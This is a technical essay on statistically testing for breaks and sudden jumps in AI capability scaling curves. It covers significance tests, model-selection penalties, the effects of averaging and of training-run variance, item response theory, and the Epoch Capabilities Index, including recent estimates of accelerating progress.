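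Here y is the list of measurements, σ is their error, and multiplying by I − A removes the part that a straight line explains. If there is no break, s follows a standard normal distribution, so the critical value is again 1.96. The test doesn't show where the break is.

To detect a change of slope, the test averages the hinges (x − ψ)₊ over an evenly spaced grid of candidate breakpoints ψ, which gives a parabola. With equally spaced models, it therefore only checks whether adding a squared term improves the straight-line fit. A significant result means that F bends, but a smooth curve can bend too, so the test can't show that there is a corner.

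For level jumps, statisticians have published tables of critical values. D'Angelo reproduces one from 1979 that requires a t-statistic of 3.66 for ten observations and 3.16 for fifty, where an ordinary t-test would require 2.31 and 2.01. In simulations with 20 observations, the pseudo-score test detected a real jump 43% of the time and the older test 34%. With 50 observations, the rates were 81% and 77%. The jump was apparently as large as the standard deviation of a single observation. (The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.3 for a jump of 1, but neither test could miss a jump that large so often.)

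These tables assume that performance is flat on both sides of the jump. A steadily rising capability curve has a higher average in its second half than in its first, so a test without a slope term would find a jump on almost every benchmark. Published tables also assume the same error variance for all observations, which isn't true of success rates.

Evaluators are usually safer simulating their own critical values. They fit the single power law, use it to generate thousands of artificial sets of right and wrong answers with the real number of questions, and run the complete search on each set. The critical value is the statistic that only 5% of these sets exceed. This method handles unequal errors, models with no successes and any search procedure.

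### How large a break seven models can reveal

If a model answers n questions independently and succeeds on a share p of them, the standard error of F is approximately

SE(F) = √[(1 − p)/(np)] / |log p|

For p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error of F is 0.05/(0.5 × 0.693), or 0.14. With the same n, it is smallest at a success rate of about 20% (0.12) and rises quickly at high success rates, reaching 0.32 at 90%. Four successes in 4,000 attempts are enough to estimate F to within about 0.07, because a large relative error in a very small p barely changes its double logarithm.

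Now suppose that seven models, each √10 times as large as the last, all have an error of 0.15 in F. Neighbouring models are 1.15 apart in x. If the break is known to lie at the middle model, ordinary regression gives the slope change a standard error of

SE(δ) = 0.15 / (1.15 × √1.86) ≈ 0.10

The 1.86 is the part of the hinge's variation that a straight line can't fit. The table shows how large the estimated slope change must be to be significant at the 5% level.

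| What the evaluator wants to show | Required slope change |
|---|---|
| A break at the middle model, chosen in advance | 0.19 |
| A break found by searching, at the middle model | 0.23 |
| A break found by searching, at the second or sixth model | 0.44 |
| A corner at the middle model, and not a parabola | 0.68 |

A slope change of 0.2 is substantial. If α rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the growth in model size needed to raise success from 10% to 90% falls from about 480-fold to about 80-fold. A test on seven models would still miss a change of this size almost half the time, even with the break chosen in advance. The change would have to be about 0.27 for the test to detect it four times out of five.

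The last row of the table shows that the exponent would have to more than double, from 0.5 to nearly 1.2, before a test on these seven models could distinguish a sharp corner from an ordinary curve. The models are also so far apart that a narrow but smooth bend could lie between two neighbours.

Level jumps are also difficult to detect. If the evaluator knows that a jump lies between the fourth and fifth models, the estimate of its size has a standard error of 0.23, so only a drop in F of about 0.45 or more is detectable. A drop that size would raise success from 30% to 46% between those two models, on top of the normal trend.

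Assuming an equal error of 0.15 for all seven models is optimistic for two reasons. First, the errors can't all be that size with only 100 questions. With α = 0.5 and a middle model at 50%, the success rates run from 2% to 88% and the errors from 0.13 to 0.29, which raises the standard error of the slope change to 0.12. Second, an error of 0.15 allows for almost no variation beyond chance differences in the choice of questions. If differences in the models' training data and methods add scatter of 0.3 in F, the standard error of the slope change rises to 0.21, more than double its value under the equal-error assumption, and asking more questions hardly reduces it.

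In that case, adding models helps more than adding questions, especially if the models are very large or very small. Adding one model ten times the size of the largest would reduce the standard error in the original example from 0.10 to 0.07.

### Penalties for extra constants

Instead of testing for a break, an evaluator can score each rival curve by how well it fits and subtract something for complexity. Two common scores for m models are

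AICc = m·log(RSS/m) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(m − k − 1)

BIC = m·log(RSS/m) + k·log m

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k the number of fitted constants, including the error variance. The curve with the lower score wins.

With seven models, AICc and BIC can give opposite answers. A straight line has k = 3, and two slopes with an unknown break have k = 5. The break gets the better AICc only if it reduces the squared error about 3,000-fold, which will practically never happen. It gets the better BIC with a 43% reduction. A straight line through seven points leaves five degrees of freedom, so any two extra constants would remove about 40% of the squared error on average, even from pure noise. Choosing by BIC will therefore find many breaks that aren't there. For the broken power law with one break and a floor, k is 7 and the AICc formula no longer works.

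Evaluators don't need to estimate the error variance if they know each score's sampling error and if other scatter is negligible. AICc then loses its small-sample correction and becomes plain AIC, which accepts a break with a z-score above 2. After a search over seven models, noise alone can produce a z-score that high up to 14% of the time, so simulation is still the better guide.

In *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026) studied how an image classifier improves as people label more pictures for it. They used BIC to choose the number and positions of breakpoints, but they counted a transition only if at least two of the quantities they tracked changed slope near the same point and a different quantity became the largest there. Agreement between quantities is useful evidence, provided they aren't just different ways of scoring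 the same answers.

*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) applies a stricter rule to simulated physical and biological systems. It tracks how much a system fluctuates as an outside condition slowly changes. Near a tipping point, the variance should grow towards infinity as a power law, while far from one a straight line may fit just as well. Starting with the eighth measurement, the method compares the two fits after each new point. It raises an alarm only when AICc favours the power law by at least 10 in three consecutive comparisons.

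In all 100 simulations of one such system, the alarm came before the tipping point. Estimates of the tipping point's location varied a good deal, and those from the earliest alarms were much too early. Applying the same rule to a capability curve would require at least ten models to get any result. Few model families have that many sizes, but training snapshots can easily provide enough data points.

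### BIG-Bench's emergence score

BIG-Bench has a simpler measure of sudden gains, which Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen its tasks. It involves no fitted curve. If y₁ to y_m are the scores of m models in order of size, the emergence score is

E = ±(max y − min y) / √median[(yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²]

with a plus sign if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst. The idea is to divide the total gain by a typical step between neighbours, so that one large step among many small ones gives a high value.

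The score for steady progress rises with the number of models. If m models improve by equal steps, the total gain is m − 1 steps, so a perfectly straight line scores m − 1. Five models on a straight line score 4, and twenty score 19. With a cutoff that marks a jump in a family of five models, steady progress in a larger family would count as emergence.

It also depends on which part of a smooth curve the models happen to cover. The following scores are for seven models, each √10 times as large as the last, that follow the smooth power-law account exactly with α = 0.5:

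| Success rate of the largest model | Emergence score |
|---|---|
| 88% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 7.6 |
| 29% | 21 |
| 11% | 160 |

None of these curves has a break. The score is very large in the last row because most of the models have success rates near zero, which makes the typical step tiny. On a test with 100 questions, most of those steps would be measured as zero and the score would be infinite. The score is therefore highest where all-or-nothing scoring hides the most progress. It can still help identify tasks to examine more closely, but an evaluator would have to compare it with scores simulated from a smooth curve for the same number of models and questions.

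### A two-piece fit in a formal language

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) used a two-piece fit to measure how a transition moves when the task gets harder. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial language with a grammar and rules about which words can describe which things. For example, a telephone can ring but can't walk. Every batch of training sentences was new, so the number of training steps also measured how much data the model had seen.

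The model first learned grammar. Then, after about 1,000 steps, it went from almost never to almost always choosing verbs that suited their subjects and objects. Later, it began to match things with properties it had never seen them paired with. Partial-credit measures also changed suddenly, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create these transitions.

Percolation theory, from physics, describes how small clusters in a network suddenly merge into one that spans much of it as random links join more and more points. Lubana and colleagues treat things and properties as the points, and the pairings seen in training as the links. Once a large cluster forms, the model could infer pairings it has never seen. The theory predicts that the transition should come after a number of steps proportional to √(|E||K|), where |E| is the number of things and |K| the number of properties.

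They varied |K| from 14,800 to 38,800. When they divided the number of training steps by √|K|, the transitions in the model's choice of properties roughly lined up, as predicted. For unscrambling sentences, the curves lined up only when they divided by |K|^1.5. They checked this exponent by fitting two connected straight lines, one to the low plateau and one to the rise, and taking the point where they met as the transition. Its position grew as |K|^1.4. Over the range tested, this exponent moves the transition 3.9-fold and an exponent of 1.5 moves it 4.2-fold, so the two methods agree well.

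The agreement supports the measured exponent but doesn't show that there is a sharp break. A two-piece fit always returns a join, even for a curve that bends gently throughout. If a smooth curve shifted to the right as |K|^1.4, the join would shift by the same factor. Lubana and colleagues did not compare the two-piece fit with a smooth alternative. They also had no explanation for the exponent on unscrambling, which rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of things. The better evidence for a real transition is that several measures changed at about the same time and that the theory predicted one of the shifts. All of this evidence is about progress during training, not differences between model sizes.

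### Jumps between model tiers

Comparisons of released models have far fewer points per curve. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 49 models from eight families, grouped into 34 tiers, on conversations with people seeking emotional support. Other language models graded the replies. The study calls a change "strong emergence" only if it passes three tests at p < 0.01: a fit of the broken power law, an algorithm called PELT that divides a series into segments, and a search for an elbow in a flexible curve.

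Requiring all three is stricter than relying on one, but by less than it seems, because the tests use the same scores and an unlucky set of conversations for one model can skew the results of all three. Each family also has only about four tiers, too few to fit the six constants of a broken power law with one break. A fit would have to pool several families, and a difference between two developers' models could then look like a break in scale.

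A large gap between neighbouring tiers isn't enough by itself to reject a power law, because tiers are not evenly spaced in compute and developers often change the training data and methods from one to the next. Parameter count alone is a poor horizontal axis for this comparison. In a set of 15 Qwen models, Huang and colleagues found that quality had a rank correlation of 0.80 with model generation but only 0.57 with parameter count.

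From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, the only drop of more than one point among 26 changes of generation. The average over all nine graded qualities fell by only 0.32. An instruction to listen and not to advise unless asked raised GPT-5's score by 3.46 points, putting it above GPT-4.1's normal level. Two other judge models also found a recovery, though only about half as large. The drop was statistically solid, but it reflected GPT-5's default behavior rather than its ability. No test for a break can distinguish between the two using the scores alone.

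### Fixing the test in advance

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems more easily before seeing the data. The metric should be the success rate people care about, converted to F, with a continuous metric as a check. Lubana and colleagues warn that a continuous metric has to reflect the structure of the task. If the right answer to a sum is 21, a digit-by-digit comparison scores 22 and 11 as equally wrong, although one is off by 1 and the other by 10.

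The horizontal axis should be training compute or another measure of scale within one model family, with the training data and method held as constant as possible. If only release dates are available, a break shows that the pace of progress changed, but not that models crossed a threshold in scale. Repeated training runs at the same size need a different test, for whether the results form two clusters.

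The evaluator should then write down all four rival curves, the range in which a break could lie and the smallest slope change worth detecting. Simulations with the planned models and questions show whether the test has a reasonable chance of detecting a change that small. If it doesn't, a straight-looking F is no evidence against a break. The evaluator should fit the curves directly to the counts of successes and failures, which keeps models with no successes in the fit.

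The evaluator should hold at least one larger model out of the fit and publish each candidate curve's forecast for that model, with error bars, before testing it. A curve with a break has more freedom to fit the old points, but this gives it no advantage on a new one. The four-digit addition result shows the limits of this check. If the break lies just beyond the largest fitted model, every curve will forecast too low a score, and the evaluator will be able to tell that something changed but not what kind of change it was. Identifying the kind of change requires results from more models past the break.

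Testing many tasks requires a stricter threshold for each. If none of 200 tasks has a real break, a valid test at the 5% level will still give about ten false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tasks, which raises the required z-score to 3.66. If the break point is fixed in advance at the middle of the seven models, the slope change then has to reach 0.35 instead of 0.19.

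The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, and Huang and colleagues used both. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 5% times its rank divided by the number of tasks, and accepts every result up to that point. If 20 of the 200 tasks have p-values below 0.005, all 20 pass. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted breaks should be false. The number of tasks must include every task the evaluator examined, even those that looked too smooth to test.

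## Thresholds hidden by averages and by single training runs

The tests for a break all start from one score per model, usually an average over many questions, and the model usually comes from a single training run. Averaging can hide thresholds in single skills, and it can also bend a curve when no threshold exists. Relying on a single run can make a gradual change look like a jump.

### How small thresholds add up to a power law

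Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or a method for adding numbers. They call these pieces quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, so every quantum has its own threshold. They also assume that models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and that usefulness follows a power law. The kth quantum then helps with a share of predictions

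p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Suppose that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that its loss is b if the model lacks the quantum and a if the model has it. A model with the first n quanta has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L_n − a ∝ n^(−α)

If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the loss follows the usual power law, with a as its floor.

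The thresholds don't show up in the average because each one changes it so little. By the same formulas, learning the nth quantum removes a share α/n of the remaining excess loss. With α = 0.34 and n = 1,000, that is 0.034%. The score on a benchmark that tested only this quantum would jump when the model learned it. Michaud and colleagues expect a benchmark score to jump if it depends on one quantum or on several that models learn at about the same scale, and to rise gradually if models learn the relevant quanta at widely different scales.

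They tested the mechanism on an artificial problem of 500 small tasks. Each task asked whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even, and task frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each task plateaued and then dropped, at a model size or training time that differed between tasks, while the average loss fell roughly as a power law. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain these drops, because loss is a continuous metric. But the exponents didn't match the theory exactly. For training time, the theory predicted 0.29 and the experiment gave about 0.45.

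The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss fell at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions draw on many quanta, but they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance.

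They also tried to find the quanta directly by grouping tokens for which training would adjust the model's parameters in similar ways. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08. The difference is within their margin of error of at least 0.2, but the method isn't very reliable. On the artificial problem, where the true exponent was 1.4, it gave about 1.1.

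Loss can follow a power law even if individual skills have no thresholds. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions, but suggests, based on its model, that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the average loss whether individual skills appear suddenly.

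Average success rates can also hide thresholds. Suppose each question on a benchmark has a threshold value of N, below which every model fails and above which every model succeeds. If the share of questions with thresholds below N is exp(−cN^(−α)), the benchmark's average follows the smooth power-law account exactly, and F is a straight line. To detect the thresholds, an evaluator has to measure the success rate on each question separately, with enough attempts to distinguish a gradual rise, such as from 1% to 5% to 20%, from a jump from 0 to 100%.

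### How averaging can bend F without a threshold

The opposite error is to see a break in an average when every question follows the same smooth law. Suppose half the questions on a test have c = 1, half have c = 1,000, and all have α = 0.5.

| Relative model size | Success on easy half | Success on hard half | Average | F of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0% | 18% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 45% | −0.23 |
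| 10,000 | 99% | 0.005% | 49.5% | −0.35 |
| 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | 68% | −0.97 |
| 100 million | 99.99% | 90% | 95% | −3.02 |

On any single question, F falls by 2.30 with every hundredfold increase in model size. For the average, it falls by 0.76, 0.12, 0.61 and 2.05 over successive hundredfold increases. The curve flattens while models can solve nearly all of the easy half of the questions but can't yet solve the hard half, which keeps the average close to 50%. It steepens once they begin to solve the hard half.

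An evaluator who had only the last three models would see F steepen and might classify the task as accelerated emergence. Forecasts would also be too low. Extending the line through the third and fourth models gives 81% for the fifth, which scores 95%.

The bend disappears if the evaluator takes the negative logarithm of each question's success rate, −log p, before averaging. The average over these questions is then 500.5N^(−0.5), an exact power law. OpenAI used this kind of average in its HumanEval forecasts. But the method requires a measurable success rate on every question. Models of size 10,000 solve a hard question about once in 22,000 attempts, which repeated sampling can detect, while models of size 100 practically never solve one.

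### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

The two groups in this example both improve with scale. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report cases where one group gets worse while the other gets better. They tested 56 open models on six multiple-choice tasks with apparent jumps, including MMLU, an arithmetic test and Persian-QA from BIG-Bench. Their metric is

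−(q\* − 1)²

averaged over questions, where q\* is the correct option's share of the probability on all the options. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, it ignores how the model divides the rest among the wrong options. Higher is better, and 0 is perfect.

For each task, they picked by eye the training compute at which accuracy began to climb, about 3·10^22 FLOPs for MMLU. They then sorted the questions by how well models below that point answered them. Scores on the hardest questions first fell with scale and later rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. Below the chosen point, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It climbed once scores on the easiest questions began to rise again.

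Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction that small models learn to follow. One MMLU question asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the size at which performance starts to climb gave the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 18%, and gave "hot to cold without external energy" 29%. Wu and Lo take this as a sign that the models failed to account for the "doesn't". For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest double descent as the explanation, a known pattern in which networks get better, then worse, then better again as they grow.

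Sorting questions by the results could itself produce part of this pattern. Suppose the smallest models give each option 25%, and slightly larger ones put 60% on an arbitrary option. A question would be labeled easy if that option happened to be right. Scores would then rise on the "easy" questions and fall on the "hard" ones, and both would drift back when larger models favored different options.

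Some of Wu and Lo's examples look like this. When asked which of four things is made from cacao seeds, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model gave chocolate a probability of 71%, while the 1-billion-parameter model gave chocolate and soy sauce 32% each. It seems unlikely that only the smaller model had learned the answer.

Wu and Lo found no such pattern on three tasks where scores improve steadily with scale, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But small models' results on those tasks probably reflect more real knowledge, so sorting questions by those results would pick out ones that really are easy. A better check would sort the questions using one set of models and plot the scores of another, or use a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from models.

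They also used the groups to forecast the climb from the models below it. They fitted one polynomial to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, averaged the two, and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU this predicted a climb, while the usual S-shaped fit to accuracy did not. But they chose the polynomials knowing which shapes to expect. A quadratic fitted to a dip has to rise after it, and more flexible polynomials forecast badly. They also had to see the climb before they could choose the cutoff. The forecast shows that separating questions by difficulty can reveal trends that the average hides, but it is weak evidence that the method would work on a new task.

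### Smooth averages over long agent tasks

Averages over agent tasks can be even smoother. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark by ByteDance Seed, has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours and can submit their work repeatedly for scoring. ByteDance Seed ran five models three times on every task and tracked the best score so far over time. The resulting curves show progress with working time instead of model size, but averaging has the same effect.

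Some single tasks showed steady gains, while others had long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. The average over all 134 tasks closely followed

S(t) = S_max / [1 + (t_mid/t)^β]

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β sets the steepness. This curve explained about 99.8% of the variation in the averages (R² = 0.998). The fit improved steadily as ByteDance Seed averaged over more tasks.

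Averaging explains much of the smoothness. If one run goes from 0 to 100 on one task, the average over 134 tasks and three runs rises by only 0.25 points. That is less than the fitted curves' typical error of 0.39 points, so the jump would not be detectable in the average.

In one task, an agent had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, but only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Between the fourth and fifth hours, it worked out how to adjust the masses of the source, and one component of the score rose from 64 to 89. Because that component had a weight of 0.30, the change added about 7 points to the task score and less than 0.02 points to the benchmark average.

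ByteDance Seed explains the curve with a theory in which each solved part of a task helps to unlock others. Progress is then fastest when about half the parts are solved. But the fit hardly distinguishes this theory from others, because three other S-shaped curves had typical errors of 0.40 points, almost as low. One of them, the log-Gompertz curve, can be rewritten as

S(t) = S_max · exp(−Kt^(−c))

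which is the smooth power-law formula with time in place of model size, multiplied by a ceiling. ByteDance Seed also acknowledges that if tasks reach their halfway points at very different times, the average can still be a smooth S. Its steepness would then partly describe how spread out those times are, and would say little about how suddenly any one task improves.

The average is still useful for forecasting. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the average scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within one point. But forecasting a particular dangerous task requires that task's own curve.

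### Training runs that split into two groups

Even when each task is measured separately, results can still depend on luck in training, because two runs with the same data and model size can differ in their random starting values and the order of the training examples. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues at Harvard trained small transformers 200 times at each size on addition and 250 times at each size on counting. They then tested the models on longer problems than those used in training. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, and they trained the counting models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60.

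At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. Drawing one run at each size and joining the points could therefore give almost any curve. On counting, one random seed produced a sudden jump by BIG-Bench's emergence score and another produced a nearly straight rise. (A seed fixes the random choices in a run, but using the same seed at two model sizes doesn't make the runs similar in any meaningful way.)

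The two groups could have been a product of exact-match scoring, so the Harvard group also used a continuous metric, the maximum token loss. For each test problem, it takes the loss on every token of the correct answer, given the correct tokens before it, and keeps the largest:

error = average over problems of max_i [−log P(token i | problem and earlier correct tokens)]

If the largest loss is below 0.69, every correct token has a probability above 50%, and a model that always picks the most probable token gets the whole answer right. The metric has no cutoff, yet on addition the runs formed two groups. The groups were less distinct on counting, where fewer runs failed.

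On addition, the most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly grew gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The average over all runs is

average = π·s + (1 − π)·f

where π is the chance that a run succeeds, s is the average score of the successful runs and f is that of the failed ones. If π rises slowly from 10% to 90%, the average rises slowly too, but each single run still lands near s or near f.

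This formula can also explain a decline. On the counting task, widening the models first lowered average accuracy and then raised it. The successful runs kept improving as the models widened, so the dip came from a fall in π.

The study did find one abrupt change. In the smallest addition models, no run could handle the longer numbers, but highly successful runs appeared once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer (an attention head is a component that draws information from earlier tokens). This looks like a real threshold in what the network can learn, though depth and head count change in whole steps, so there was no model in between to test. The threshold came at a smaller model size than the jump in the most common result, so an evaluator with one run per size would probably have put it too high.

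### Two groups on MMLU and in grammar

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the Harvard group approximated it using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole network further on a mix of news text and MMLU practice questions. In the main experiments, they repeated this 80 times per setting.

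With 5% practice questions in the mix, most of the smaller models scored close to 0 on MMLU because they didn't give answers in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, the runs split into one group near 0 and another at or above 25%, which is the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% practice questions, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter models already scored in that range consistently with 10% practice questions. A plot with one run per setting could easily show a jump between any two of these settings.

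The split also appeared in the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, not just in accuracy. Hartigan's dip test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the results and the closest one with a single peak, confirmed it. For the 0.5-billion-parameter models trained with 10% practice questions, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand times if the true distribution had one peak. The log-likelihood also revealed separate groups among the weakest models, which all had zero accuracy. But the ordinary training loss varied smoothly around one peak, so runs can have similar loss curves and differ greatly on a task.

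This is good evidence that a continuous metric doesn't always remove a jump. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because the two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer with a letter. All 80 models also shared most of their starting parameters, so the spread between fully independent runs could be larger or smaller.

A third experiment tested grammar by training small models from scratch on artificial English sentences, with 80 runs per setting. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model has to move the main verb's "does" to the front. The training questions also fitted a wrong rule, which is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. With three layers, the runs clustered around 70% correct. With six, most scored 100%, but some scored 0 because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

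The grammar results also show that π doesn't always change gradually. As the researchers added sentences that favour the correct rule, the average over 80 runs jumped from near 0 to about 80% when these made up 10% of the sentences they varied. The runs at 10% still fell into two groups, but the share that succeeded must have risen steeply from the previous setting. The researchers would need to test smaller steps to tell whether the rise was abrupt.

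### One frontier model per scale

Developers of the largest models normally release only one model at a given size, so evaluators can't measure how much scores would vary between training runs. Suppose that runs at five successive sizes succeed with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and that a successful run scores 80% and a failed one 2%. The average over many runs would rise in equal steps from 10% to 72%. With one run per size, there is a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 2% to 80%, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes, and a 41% chance that the score drops at least once as size increases.

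A hundred thousand attempts by one model measure that model's success rate precisely, but they count as only one observation of π. If only one run is trained and it fails, the 95% upper limit on π is 95%. The limit falls to 63% if three out of three runs fail, and to 26% if ten out of ten fail. The error bars in a test for a break therefore have to include the spread between training runs.

A safety evaluation that finds no dangerous ability in one model is weak evidence about the next model of the same size. If 20% of training runs at that size produce the ability and ten developers each train one model independently, the chance that at least one model acquires it is 89%. Ideally, a forecast should give both the chance that a model acquires the ability and the score it would reach if it did.

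Evaluators can estimate the spread on smaller models by training dozens of them or by partly resetting an open model, as the Harvard group did. Comparing several developers' models at similar compute takes less additional compute, but the effects of different data and methods are then hard to separate from luck. Nobody has shown that frontier models split into two groups this way, and the largest model in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* had 1.5 billion parameters.

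Averaging over many skills reduces the effect of luck if a model acquires each skill independently. A model with a 50% chance of acquiring each of 100 skills will usually acquire between 40 and 60, so average scores can change smoothly across successive models even though nobody could have predicted which skills each would have. The average can still jump when many questions require the same skill. On MMLU, a model that hasn't learned the answer format fails thousands of questions, so the average jumps when a model learns it.

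## Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Testing for a break in a capability trend requires results from many models, and a single benchmark rarely separates enough of them. If a benchmark is hard enough to distinguish this year's models, last year's models score near zero and next year's will probably score near 100%. To get a longer capability curve, researchers have to combine several benchmarks, and how they combine them can add a bend to the curve or remove one.

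### What ten points are worth

A gain of ten percentage points means about five more correct answers in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which had 48 problems, and about 1,400 more on MMLU. On a four-option test, a rise from 25% to 35% becomes a rise from 0% to 13% once the evaluator corrects for guessing. If the answer key is wrong on a tenth of the questions, a model that has gone from 80% to 90% can't score much higher, however much it improves.

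Scores also depend on the checkpoint weights and the grader. An agent can gain ten points of partial credit on easy checkpoints without finishing any more tasks. On Bank-World, changing only the judge model raised one agent's average by six points.

Even on one well-made test, a ten-point gain in the middle of the range and a ten-point gain near the top can represent very different amounts of improvement. To compare these gains, evaluators need a theory of how scores depend on ability.

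### Item response theory

Psychometricians, who study mental tests, developed item response theory to compare people who had answered different questions. The usual formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the question separates strong from weak. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The formula is a straight line in the log-odds:

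log[p / (1 − p)] = a(θ − b)

With a = 1, raising a score from 45% to 55% takes 0.4 units of ability, and raising it from 88% to 98% takes 1.9. On a test with a = 2, each gain takes half as much. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together make the observed answers most probable. The unit of the scale is arbitrary, and so is the zero point, because adding 1 to every θ and every b leaves the predictions unchanged.

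The theory assumes that one number describes a model's ability, that answers are independent once this number is fixed, and that success rises with ability along an S-shaped curve that differs between questions only in position and steepness. The second assumption fails badly for the MMLU models that missed thousands of questions because they hadn't learned the answer format. For four-option multiple-choice questions, evaluators can add a constant for guessing, so that the curve starts at 25% instead of zero. They can also give every question the same steepness, called discrimination. This gives the Rasch model, in which a given gain in ability raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every question.

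In 1982, Geoff Masters extended the Rasch model to questions with graded scores. In his partial credit model, a task scored from 0 to m has a difficulty δ for each extra point:

log[P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − δ_k

Suppose a task has two checkpoints in a fixed order, with δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 2.

| Ability θ | Neither checkpoint | First only | Both | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 30% |
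| 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 70% |
| 3 | 1% | 27% | 72% | 85% |

The δ values don't convert directly into step success rates. At θ = 1, the agent passes the first checkpoint 79% of the time, while the logistic formula with a difficulty of 0 would give 73%. The two figures differ because δ₁ compares only the runs that scored 0 with those that scored exactly 1, and leaves out the runs that went on to score 2.

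Masters's model still assumes that a single ability governs every step, so θ can hide a bottleneck step that AI models learn suddenly, as the fraction of checkpoints passed can. Checking the model's fit at each step would reveal it. Of the two best-known common scales for AI, one uses each benchmark's overall score and the other counts each attempt as a pass or a failure, so neither uses graded steps.

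### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, applied the logistic formula to whole benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

They fitted this to existing results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

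The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose one model scores 88% on an easy benchmark with D = 0 and α = 1, which puts its capability at 2.0. Another scores 27% on a harder benchmark with D = 3 and α = 2, which puts it higher, at 2.5. But D and α have to be estimated from other models tested on both benchmarks. The comparison is less reliable if there are only a few such models, or if most come from one developer whose models are unusually good at one of the subjects.

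Among models that advanced the state of the art, capability grew by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The public index uses larger units, on which GPT-5 scores about 150, but the change of units doesn't affect any test for a break. To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fit a trend with a single breakpoint. In simulated data, they could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. They note that a real acceleration might be more gradual than their test assumes.

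Epoch AI has since put the breakpoint on the public index in April 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after that date, about 90% faster than before. A later estimate, with data to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The best public scores therefore began rising faster in 2024 but have shown no second acceleration.

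Progress in Anthropic's models may have sped up again. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the report's main estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

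People dispute whether this estimate reflects a one-time jump in level or a change of slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then rose at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper line. His argument is reasonable, but few people can check it, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate's interval is also too narrow if anyone chose October 2025 as the breakpoint after seeing the scores, for the same reason that searching for a break invalidates an ordinary F-test.

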